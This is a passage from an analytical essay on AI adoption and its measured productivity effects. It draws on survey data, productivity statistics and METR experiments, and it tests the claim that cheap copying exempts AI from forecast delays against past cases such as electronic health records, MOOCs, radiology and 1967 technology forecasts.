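| Chambers of Commerce (IT Brief UK) | Published March 2026 | 94% small and mid-sized | 54% |
| Business conditions survey (ONS) | June 2026 | Ten or more staff | 35% |
| Government telephone survey (Ingham) | January to April 2026 | Five or more staff | 32% |

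Differences in the survey questions partly explain why the figures differ. Growth in adoption doesn't, because the highest figure is also the oldest. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that included machine learning for data processing, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if it ticked any item. A list helps people remember things they would otherwise forget, and some of these items have little to do with chatbots. Only 41% of firms in the four countries ticked text generation with large language models.

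In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI, which makes the effect of wording easier to see. It had asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and it began asking about AI in any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* called the old question confusing, because a software company may not think of itself as producing goods, and firms also use AI in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, estimated adoption at 46.6% from its customers' spending, though Epoch AI warns that those customers may be early adopters.

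*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share of firms saying they use AI rose from just under 10% in September to about 18% at the end of the year. The share had been growing by about four points a year, so real growth probably accounts for only about one of those eight points, and a new survey question for the rest. In manufacturing, the new question raised the figure from about 5% to about 12%.

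Weighting matters as well. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers. Suppose that 15% of these small firms use AI, along with 60% of larger ones. Then

share of firms = 0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 17%

share of workers at firms that use AI = 0.27 × 15% + 0.73 × 60% ≈ 48%.

The Census figure is 18%, while the American part of the executive survey, which is weighted by employment, gives 78%. Allen considers the difference in weighting the main reason for the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the Census survey, weights the Census answers by employment and gets only 32%. That leaves 46 of the 60 points to explain. The executive survey's longer list of technologies probably accounts for some of them, and Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

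None of these surveys has a counterpart from the 1980s, so they can't show whether firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted computers. They do show that recent growth differs between the UK and the US. The UK government figure doubled from 16% in a year, and the ONS figure has nearly tripled since September 2023. The US Census figure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, although firms had expected it to reach 22% within about six months.

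Most firms that have adopted AI still use it narrowly. In the Census data, 57% of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions. The ONS finds that only 10% of UK adopters with ten or more staff report using AI extensively, and that the average number of AI technologies they use has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. British workers are ahead of their employers, with 55% reporting that they use AI for work or education. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that much of the spread bypasses institutions.

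### Computers and networks already paid for

Much of AI's early speed came from people already having the devices and networks it needs. A skeptic could argue that a fair comparison would include some of the forty years of spending on those earlier technologies. That matters for judging whether AI is more attractive than the PC was, but much less for forecasting, because people will still have their phones when the next AI product comes out. This is a good reason to expect AI to reach users faster than electricity or the PC did, and a forecast that assumed AI needed new wiring in every home would be wrong.

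Bick and colleagues' figures suggest that the installed base helped AI most outside work, where its lead over the computer is 34% to 5%. Families in the 1980s had to buy their own computers. At work, where the employer paid for the computer, AI's lead is about a year, or somewhat more on the revised figures. Employers in the early 1980s got expensive machines to a quarter of workers within three years, and AI did only a little better even though it was nearly free and needed no delivery.

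Bick and colleagues point out that equal rates of use at work don't imply equal benefits. A firm that bought an employee a costly computer presumably expected a good deal of work from it, while an employee who tries a free chatbot has only spent a few minutes. Low cost therefore speeds up adoption, but it also makes each adopter weaker evidence that the technology is changing how people work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the installed base also explains why AI's spread feels so much faster than it is. In the 1990s, people could wait years before deciding whether to use the internet, and meanwhile they often learned to use it at work or at a friend's house. With AI, they have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor once dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias and now regard it as a response to a real change. But they think most decisions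 about new features still end with people not using them.

The installed base helps most with improvements to AI that people already use. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers buy access to many companies' models, moved to the newest one within two months. Developers whose products already call one model can often switch to a better one with a small code change. This is a strong point for the exemption claim, since a factory with an electric motor had to physically replace it to get a better one.

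Google's customers switched to newer models less completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model after Google released several newer ones, although its share fell below half within about a month. Switching within weeks is also normal for software. Half of eligible iPhones moved from one version of iOS to the next within about five weeks, and 70% within about five months.

Rapid switching also involves a minority of users. In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and the share had been falling as free use grew faster. Free users mostly got weaker models, or strict limits on the best ones. For firms, quick upgrades depend on earlier work. A bank that has already connected a model to its records, tested it and trained its staff can adopt a better model in weeks, though it may have to repeat some of the tests. A bank that hasn't done that work must do it first,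 however good the new model is.

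## How much work does AI do, and has output risen?

To estimate what AI adds to output, economists have to go beyond counting users and measure how long people use it and how much time it saves them. The quarterly US survey behind Bick, Blandin and Deming's adoption figures covers both. In its May 2026 results, the share of work hours spent using AI is much smaller than the share of people who use it.

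| Generative AI at work in the US, May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use it for their job | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Work hours that people spent using it | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saved | 2.2% |

The first figure comes from Bick and colleagues' adoption series, and the next two come from *Does generative AI save time at work?* on The FRED Blog. The last comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who asked recent users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI.

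In a firm of 100 typical employees who each work 40 hours a week, about 39 used AI last week, for a total of about 250 hours. Without it, the firm would have needed about 87 more hours to do the same work, roughly what two full-time employees work in a week. The average user spent a little over six hours with AI and saved a little over two, so an hour with AI saved about 20 minutes.

AI use at work is growing, mainly because more workers are using it. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, the average user went from spending about 14.5% of their work hours with AI to 16%. The increase in users accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in hours, and heavier use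 accounts for the rest.

These figures measure human time, which is becoming a worse guide to how much work AI does. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, count the time people spend "actively using" AI. An agent that works all night on instructions that took ten minutes to write adds only ten minutes to the total. The survey's highest answer for time saved is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so a programmer whose agents did two weeks' work gives the same answer as a colleague who saved five hours. Few workers used AI this way in May 2026, but if more of them do, the survey will increasingly understate the savings.

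The estimates for single industries are also too noisy to interpret closely. In administrative and support services, the share of hours spent using AI rose from 1.6% to 8.2% in half a year. That fivefold increase more likely reflects a small sample than a real change in how people work.

### What executives have noticed

If AI were already raising output much faster than these figures suggest, senior managers should have noticed. Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives in their four-country survey how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on labor productivity (sales per employee). The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

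A firm can gain from AI without its executives noticing. Sales per employee move by several percent from year to year because of prices, competitors and the economy, so a gain of 1% or 2% is easy to miss. If competition forces a firm to pass its savings on as lower prices, sales per employee may not rise at all. Large gains at a few firms could also raise the average. If one firm in ten had become 5% more productive and the rest had not changed, the average gain would be 0.5%. But the executives' answers do rule out large gains at most firms, because executives would have noticed them.

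The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. About half of the expected gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives expect a larger gain of 2.25%, which is almost exactly what American workers say AI already saves them. Either the executives have missed some of the savings or the workers have overestimated them.

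About half of UK firms say AI has not changed the size of their workforce, according to the ONS, and many others are unsure or say the question doesn't apply. Among firms that use AI to improve their operations, 6% have reduced their headcount because of AI and 1% have increased it. Productivity can still rise while headcount stays steady if the same staff produce more.

The UK government's telephone survey, *AI adoption survey 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covers productivity directly, but it relies on businesses' own reports of the effects. Efficiency and productivity are the most common reasons UK firms give for adopting AI, according to the ONS. A manager who bought AI to save money may be reluctant to say that it failed to, so a favorable answer is weaker evidence than a record of what the firm produced.

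### From saved hours to economic growth

Experiments on single tasks have found gains much larger than 2%. Vistage, an executive coaching organization, describes field experiments at three companies in which programmers with an AI coding assistant submitted about 26% more code changes a week. In another experiment, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in about 40% less time.

These results are compatible with a small effect on the whole economy because most work consists of other tasks. The St. Louis Fed study of job tasks expresses the overall productivity gain as a sum over all tasks:

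overall gain = sum of (task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain for those who do)

If programming makes up 3% of all work, 80% of programmers use AI, and those who do produce 26% more, then AI's help with programming adds 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.26, or about 0.6%, to total economic output. The 26% comes from an experiment, but the other two numbers are assumptions. For AI to add 10% to output, it would have to help with far more kinds of work, or help far more with each.

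The survey offers a shortcut, because workers' estimates of the time they saved already combine all their tasks. If people used every saved hour to produce as much as they do in an ordinary hour, a saving of 2.2% would raise output per hour by 2.2%. Spread over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026, the gain is

2.2% ÷ 3.5 years ≈ 0.6 percentage points a year.

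The actual effect on output could be lower. One reason is that extra working time adds less when the firm has the same machines, buildings and customers as before. According to Vistage, the survey team estimated in 2025 that saving 1.6% of hours implied a productivity gain of at most 1.3%. At the same ratio, today's 2.2% saving would imply a gain of at most about 1.8%, or 0.5 points a year.

Even an extra 0.6 percentage points of growth a year would make the economy about 6% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That would matter, but it is very far from an economic takeoff. Even Christiano's slow takeoff, in which output doubles in four years, requires growth of about 19% a year.

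AI adds to a year's productivity growth only to the extent that the time it saves increases during that year. An AI tool that saves an hour this week and saved an hour in the same week last year makes the economy more productive than it would be without the tool, but it adds nothing to this year's growth. By workers' estimates, the savings rose from 1.81% of hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17% a year later, so AI added at most about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth over that year.

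### Can national statistics detect it?

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rose by 2.1% at US nonfarm businesses between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If AI added 0.4 percentage points, it accounts for about a fifth of that growth.

The 2.1% alone isn't enough to confirm that share, because productivity also grows through better machines, more skilled workers, new firms and ordinary software, and it grew before generative AI existed. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth at 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. To isolate AI's contribution, an economist would have to know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Growth of 2.1% could include 0.4 points from AI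 if productivity would otherwise have grown 1.7%, or 1.1 points if it would otherwise have grown 1%.

Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the recent rise in productivity growth to the beginning of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Productivity grew 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025, 1.2 points above the average for 2007 to 2019. By the end of that period, workers reported saving about 1.7% of their hours with AI, or about 0.6 points a year. Even if all the saved time became output, about half of the improvement must have had other causes, unless workers greatly underestimated their savings. Productivity growth over the latest year was also slower than 2.7%, although more people were using AI.

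Revisions to productivity data can be nearly as large as the effect economists are looking for. In March 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that productivity rose 2.8% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports the revised figure as 2.5%. The 2.1% for the latest year is also preliminary. It came out in early November, before the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth, so the BLS may well revise it upward.

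Quarterly figures are even less reliable. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, because output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours barely increased. The previous quarter's rate was 2.1%, revised from a first estimate of 1.4%. The jump between quarters is weak evidence of AI's effect, because AI did not become dramatically more useful to the average worker in three months.

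Labor productivity also mixes the effect of using AI with the effect of building it. It rises when workers have more equipment, so the data center boom can raise output per hour even if the customers who rent the chips gain nothing from them. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the growth that extra hours and equipment don't explain, so it is a better guide to whether AI makes the economy more efficient. But TFP is harder to estimate, because statisticians have to value all the equipment in use.

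The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows TFP, labor productivity and ten other indicators for signs of explosive, AI-driven growth. For each one, it fits a statistical model to data through 2019 and simulates how the indicator might have moved afterward if nothing fundamental had changed. A result at least as high as 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff. In mid-2026, seven of the twelve indicators were neutral, including output growth and both productivity measures, and three gave mild evidence.

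The two indicators with strong evidence were the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of software and research in business assets. The researchers point out that both had been rising for years before generative AI, so AI need not be the cause. The same caution applies to the fall in workers' share of US output to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The researchers see no decisive evidence of takeoff, but their test is demanding enough that it could easily miss a contribution of half a point a year.

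### Can workers judge how much time they save?

To estimate how much time AI saved, a worker has to imagine the same week without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed how inaccurate such estimates can be. METR recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

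The slowdown is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used models from early 2025, which were far less capable than the agents of late 2026. They also had years of experience with their projects, so they had less to learn from AI. The programmers in the company experiments gained more, especially the junior ones. The gap of almost 40 points between what people believed and what happened remains relevant, because people using better models may still misjudge how much time they save.

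In February 2026, METR reported on a larger experiment, begun in the second half of 2025, which, unlike its first trial, suggested that AI sped programmers up. Those who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the estimates were probably too low, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the experiment missed the cases where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the study.

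That difficulty will affect other researchers too, because the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will do the same work without it. A comparison limited to those who agree will understate the benefit. The refusals are some evidence that programmers value AI highly, though people can also value a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

Saved time doesn't always raise output, even when workers estimate it correctly. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may start on another report, answer email, or take a longer lunch. Only the first clearly adds to output. If the employee goes home early instead, output stays the same, and official productivity rises only if the employee records fewer hours.

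Saving one worker time may also create work for another. A manager who receives a long, AI-written memo may spend more time reading it than its author saved, and neither would subtract that time from the author's savings when answering a survey. Fortune (2026) reports that AI tools have increased the time workers spend on some tasks by as much as 346% and reduced their hours of focused work by 2%. The 346% figure is an extreme case, but an increase is plausible because easier drafting means more drafts to check.

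Changes in quality could make the true gain larger or smaller. If a lawyer spends the same three hours on a contract but catches an extra mistake, the client is better off even though no time was saved. Finishing in two hours but missing a mistake saves time and leaves the client worse off. National accounts capture such differences poorly, especially in services, and may also miss some of what AI itself provides. The ONS is considering how to record free AI software in GDP, since it has no market price.

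Denmark has some of the best evidence on what happens to saved time, because researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with similar workers who didn't use chatbots, they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. The paper's first version ruled out average effects larger than 1%, and a revision ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

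The study measured pay and hours but not output, so users may have produced more without earning more or working less, with the benefit going to employers or customers. But a saving of 3% is small enough to explain most of the result without any unmeasured gains in output. The surveys also date from late 2023 and late 2024, before agents were in wide use. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbots had created new tasks, even for people who didn't use them, such as teachers who now had to check whether students had written their own homework.

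### Small effects, or early ones?

One possible reading is that generative AI, as people now use it, is a modestly useful office tool. It helps with writing, research and programming, but these make up a limited part of most jobs, and some of the saved time is wasted. Reported savings barely grew, from 2.16% of hours in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.17% in the second. On this reading, growth will fade once everyone with the most suitable jobs has adopted AI.

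The effects may instead be at an early stage. Reported savings rose by about half between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also stalled in mid-2025 before growing again, so one flat quarter is weak evidence of a lasting plateau. The May survey also came before the release of several major new models, including Claude Opus 5 in July.

The St. Louis Fed study adds evidence that people learn to use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. Workers who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, or about 9% more. Those early adopters may be keener on technology, so the study also looked at workers whose jobs happened to include tasks for which AI was popular. These workers were more likely to use AI for their other tasks and at home. This suggests that learning to use AI for one purpose makes it easier to use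 for another, although people who like technology may also choose jobs with such tasks.

According to the study, the gains could also grow if firms and regulators removed obstacles to particular uses, better models helped more with each task, or people shifted their time toward work in which AI makes them more productive. The gains have plenty of room to grow. Only 8% of receptionists used AI at work, for instance, compared with 54% predicted from what the technology can do. Some economists also expect measured productivity to lag while firms invest in new ways of working, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

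The evidence fits the second reading somewhat better, because use and savings are still growing and the models are improving quickly. But early effects can arrive slowly. Reported savings have grown by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace they would not reach 5% of hours until early 2032. Agents that complete whole projects could speed up this growth, but the survey shows no sign of that so far.

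Neither reading supports the exemption claim for economic output. If the effects are small, forecasts of a large boost to output should be lower. If they are early, output lags behind adoption, and the discount for friction is meant to account for that delay. This reasoning doesn't extend to forecasts of AI capability, because so few researchers build AI that a national survey could miss even a dramatic increase in their productivity.

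The best way to distinguish between the two readings would be to follow the same firms for several years and link their use of AI to records of sales, prices and hours, as the Danish study did for pay. If the effects are early, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that adopted it in 2025, and the lead should grow. If the effects are small, the lead should level off soon after adoption. Researchers would have to account for Yotzov and colleagues' finding that productive firms are more likely to adopt AI.

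It would also help to track the time saved per hour of AI use, which is now about 20 minutes. A steady rise would suggest that people are getting better at using AI or that the models are helping them more. If it stays the same, total savings can grow only if people spend more hours with AI. Industry statistics offer another test, because 58% of UK firms in information and communication use AI, compared with 13% in construction. If the productivity gap between such industries grows beyond its pre-2022 size, that would be hard to explain if AI's effects were negligible. The executives' three-year forecasts can be checked around the end of 2028.

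## Did cheap copying make earlier digital forecasts more accurate?

The executives' forecasts have two more years to run, but the deadlines for many older forecasts about digital technology have passed. Those forecasts are the most direct test of whether software avoids the delays that made past forecasts premature. Electronic health records, free university courses and AI in radiology are useful cases because the forecasters gave dates and copying the product was never the hard part.

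### Electronic health records

In 2005 most American medical records were still on paper. In the RAND study *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005), Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated what the country could save by switching to electronic records. Their model started in 2004 and had 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices switching by the end of 2018. More efficient care would then save about $77 billion a year and fewer medication errors about $4.5 billion more, a total of nearly 5% of national health spending at the time. The largest saving, $35 billion, would come from shorter hospital stays.

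The team allowed for some friction. In the model, a doctor's office lost 15% of its productivity for three months after installing a system, and the savings built up slowly. But the team attributed earlier findings of no benefit, or even harm, to poor or unfinished implementation. The estimate also assumed that different providers' systems could exchange records and that staff would use the systems well. The researchers therefore called the savings "potential" and wrote that they were not predicting them. Companies that sold health technology, including Cerner and General Electric, sponsored the work.

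The caveat was not widely repeated. Even Kellermann and Jones (2013), two of the team's colleagues at RAND, call the savings a prediction in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. They say the team's paper gave momentum to federal efforts to promote electronic records. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them. A US government data page, *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), reports the results.

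| Share with electronic records | 2008 | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 9% | 44% | 98% | over 99% |
| Office-based physicians | 17% | 40% | 82% | 91% |

Adoption, helped by federal money, therefore came close to the 90% that the model assumed for 2018. The savings were slower to appear. Kellermann and Jones published a reassessment in *Health Affairs* in January 2013. According to RAND's summary of it, *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information Technology* (2013), the evidence on efficiency and safety was mixed, and annual health spending had grown by $800 billion. The growth in spending doesn't show that the savings failed to appear, because the full $81 billion would have offset only about a tenth of it. The mixed evidence on efficiency matters more, because the 2005 model projected that savings would reach $59 billion a year by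 2013.

Kellermann and Jones found that none of the 2005 assumptions held. Most systems couldn't exchange records with a rival's system. Doctors found the software hard to use, perhaps because they were not the vendors' main customers. Insurers still mostly paid for each service, so a hospital that kept patients healthier could lose income. Hillestad and colleagues had warned about this in 2005, noting that hospitals and doctors would pay for the systems while insurers and patients collected most of the savings. Making the software cheaper to copy would not have solved any of these problems.

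Kellermann and Jones nevertheless defend the original analysis and expect the savings to follow once its conditions are met. That defense makes the estimate almost impossible to refute, because any shortfall can be blamed on unmet conditions. For a policymaker who had budgeted for $81 billion, meeting those conditions was the whole problem. The reassessment also came early, when fewer than half of hospitals and doctors had electronic records, so it shows that the savings were behind schedule in 2013 but not how large they were by 2018.

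### Free university courses

A recorded lecture costs almost nothing to copy, and a computer can grade a million quizzes. In 2012 three new organizations, Coursera, edX and Udacity, used this to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), free to anyone with an internet connection.

Expectations for online teaching were already high. Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012), conducted with the Pew Research Center in the fall of 2011, asked 1,021 internet experts and users to choose between two descriptions of higher education in 2020. In one, universities had adopted distance learning en masse, mixed online with classroom teaching, and tailored graduation requirements to the student. In the other, little had changed. The first description was chosen by 60% of respondents and the second by 39%. The respondents were not a random sample, and many wrote that the outcome would fall somewhere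 between the two.

One respondent, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, based his forecast almost entirely on cheap copying. He saw no sense in thousands of teachers writing and delivering the same lecture when everyone could share the best one. He expected teaching in person to become more like tutoring and thought universities would probably survive. Coursera's co-founder Daphne Koller planned to reach people around the world who had no access to a university. The early growth of online courses seemed to support such hopes. In 2013 Scientific American's *Massive Open Online Courses, aka MOOCs, Transform Higher Education and Science* quoted a Stanford sociologist who had watched higher education for 25 years and had never seen anything move so fast.

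*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) checked these hopes against records of every course that Harvard and MIT had taught on edX up to May 2018. The courses reached a large audience, with 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people, but 52% of those who registered for a course never opened it. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in the 2015–16 academic year and had halved a year later. Of the people who joined in 2012–13, 38% took another course the following year, compared with about 10% of those who joined in 2016–17. Completion rates also stayed low.

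| Share who completed a course | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened it | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Those who said they meant to finish | 11.5% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for a certificate | 44.2% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

The top row makes the courses look worse than they were. Signing up cost nothing, so many people were only browsing, and someone who wanted a single lecture on probability may have left satisfied. About half of the people who paid finished, but they made up less than 5% of those who opened a course in 2017–18. Koller's plan also depended on bringing in new students from places with few universities, and the least developed countries accounted for only about 3% of that year's enrollments and 1.4% of its certificates.

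Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite earlier research that found online learners got their most important support from advisers, tutors and fellow students. These people can't be copied, and paying advisers and tutors pushes the price back up. By 2018 the MOOC companies were charging for material that had been free and helping universities sell online master's degrees, such as a $22,000 MBA from the University of Illinois. These degrees cost a half or a quarter as much as typical American online ones, mostly because classes were larger and computers did more of the grading. Cheap copying therefore lowered the price of some degrees, but the benefit was much smaller than its advocates had promised.

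In the spring of 2020, the survey's target year, the pandemic closed campuses, and universities moved their teaching to video calls within weeks. Someone grading the forecast literally could mark mass adoption of distance learning as correct, though nobody in 2011 could have based that forecast on the pandemic. The software had been ready for years, but teachers and students had preferred the classroom, and most of them returned to it when they could. Friction can last for years after the technology works, but it can also ease very quickly when people have no alternative.

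### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's deadline for AI to beat radiologists was less definite than people usually remember. When he advised that we stop training radiologists, he gave AI five years, then immediately added that it might take ten, The New Republic reports. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, recalls that neither of the other two prominent AI researchers on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

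The prediction about AI has held up fairly well over the ten years. Knowable Magazine describes radiology in 2026 as by far the most active area of medical AI, with software that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. A young doctor in the field, writing in The New Republic in 2024, judged that AI still couldn't do what a radiologist does. Both can be right, because a program may find tumors in chest scans better than a doctor can and still be unable to decide which scan a patient needs or discuss the result with a surgeon.

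The advice to stop training radiologists in 2016 turned out to be wrong. An American medical graduate takes about five years to become a radiologist, so the advice made sense only if hospitals would need fewer radiologists in the 2020s, and they need more. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The New Republic's writer knows people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, which can only have made radiologists scarcer.

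Friction explains some of this, but perhaps not most of it. Radiologists who spoke to CNN credited an aging population and doctors' growing use of scans. AI can also add to the demand. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image. If quicker readings let a hospital offer more scans, it may hire more radiologists even though it adopted the software without delay. The number of radiologists is therefore a poor measure of how far AI has spread in radiology. A better measure would be the share of scans that doctors still read even though software could safely read them alone. It would also help to know which rules or habits keep doctors reading those scans.

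One company has done something close to what Hinton expected. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese chain with more than 150 preventive medicine branches that interprets 7 to 8 million medical images a year. iKang gave the first reading of each image to AI and ended up with fewer radiologists. The Mayo Clinic also uses AI, but it enlarged its radiology staff by 55% over the past decade. Better software probably doesn't explain the difference. A screening chain reads huge numbers of similar images from mostly healthy people, and its managers can reorganize the work in every branch at once. A hospital that treats complicated illnesses has much less freedom to do so. Because the organization mattered more than the cost of a copy, the comparison is evidence against the claim that low copying costs exempt AI from forecast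 errors caused by real-world friction. It also suggests that Hinton's forecast wasn't simply wrong, since it came roughly true in a suitable organization within his ten years.

### How far can three cases go?

People remember these three forecasts because they disappointed, so they are useless for estimating how often digital forecasts predict change too early. Three failures could mean that most forecasts failed, if only five comparable ones were made, or that software forecasters have an excellent record, if a hundred were. Some forecasts were also too low. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile phones and computers as examples of technologies that did better than even some of their own inventors expected.

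The cases also come from only two parts of the economy, medicine and education, where regulators are strict and the person who benefits often isn't the one who pays. By contrast, Hillestad and colleagues report that productivity in telecommunications, securities trading and retail grew by 6% to 8% a year in the late 1990s, after heavy investment in information technology. They attribute at least a quarter to a third of that growth to the technology. Hotels also invested but used the technology poorly and saw no sizable gain, so a 1995 forecast of quick gains from computers would have been right for securities trading but wrong for hotels.

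The cases can refute the idea that cheap copying is enough to make a forecast come true on time. One clear counterexample is enough, and online courses are the clearest of the three. They were free, they needed no installation, and millions of people signed up, yet universities went on much as before until a pandemic shut them. The cases don't show how much time a forecast should allow for friction. Hinton's ten-year limit, for example, was about right for image reading at iKang and wrong for employment at the Mayo Clinic, so no single number of added years would make it accurate for both.

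### A hundred predictions from 1967

A list of forecasts recorded in advance avoids the problem of picking famous failures. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

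About 45% of the forecasts passed overall, but when Albright sorted them into nine fields, the rate was about 80% for computing and communications and no higher than about 50% for any other field. This is the strongest statistical evidence for the exemption claim, since it suggests that forecasts about digital technology are more reliable. Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already steady by 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and their costs were falling, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

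Falling costs are not the same as cheap copying, though, since a computer in 1967 was a machine that could fill a room. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the four forecasts with the best grades, which include television broadcasts from satellites to home receivers and cheap worldwide communication through satellites, lasers and "light pipes", now called optical fibers. These forecasts came true even though companies had to launch the satellites and bury the cables. Two of the four worst-graded forecasts were about human hibernation, which failed because nobody could make it work. A third, the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, is a better example of friction, because American tests had already shown that the explosions could move earth. Albright's grades mostly separate technologies that worked from technologies that didn't.

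They also provide little evidence about economic effects. "Pervasive business use of computers", another of the top four, is a forecast about how widely computers would be used, and its success supports those who expect digital tools to spread. But none of the eight forecasts that Muehlhauser lists as best or worst concerns output or productivity. A judge could rate the forecast about business use as fully accurate without asking whether computers helped offices get more done, which economists were still disputing decades later.

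The long deadline also hides delays. Kahn and Wiener thought most of the innovations would arrive well before 2000. If they had expected one by 1980 and it came in 1999, the experts would still have graded the forecast as accurate, even though anyone who had invested based on it would have waited 19 years longer than expected. Friction mostly affects when something happens, and a test with a 33-year window can miss a delay of ten or even twenty years.

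Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters were far too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their list. They may have meant something weaker than a 90% success rate, but Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. The main list was supposed to be likelier, so they must have expected more than 83% of it to come true, nearly twice the share that did. The computing forecasts came close to that standard, but a typical field had only about eleven forecasts, so a single forecast could make the difference between 80% and 90%. Muehlhauser also notes that nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967, which leaves open whether the computing forecasts were insightful or merely obvious.

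Other people's grades provide limited further evidence. The futurist Andy Hines independently reviewed the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly come true and another 25% had come close, which supports the overall result. Grades for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extending exponential trends in computing, vary much more. According to Hines, Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were right, while the programmer Dan Luu put his accuracy at 7%. The two may have graded different predictions, and a forecaster has a reason to grade himself generously. Luu accuses Kurzweil of rounding facts up in his own favor, but also blames his assumption that exponential progress must continue, which is close to the method Albright recommends. If Luu is even roughly right, forecasts of what people will do with computing power can be unreliable even when the trend in computing power is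 reliable.

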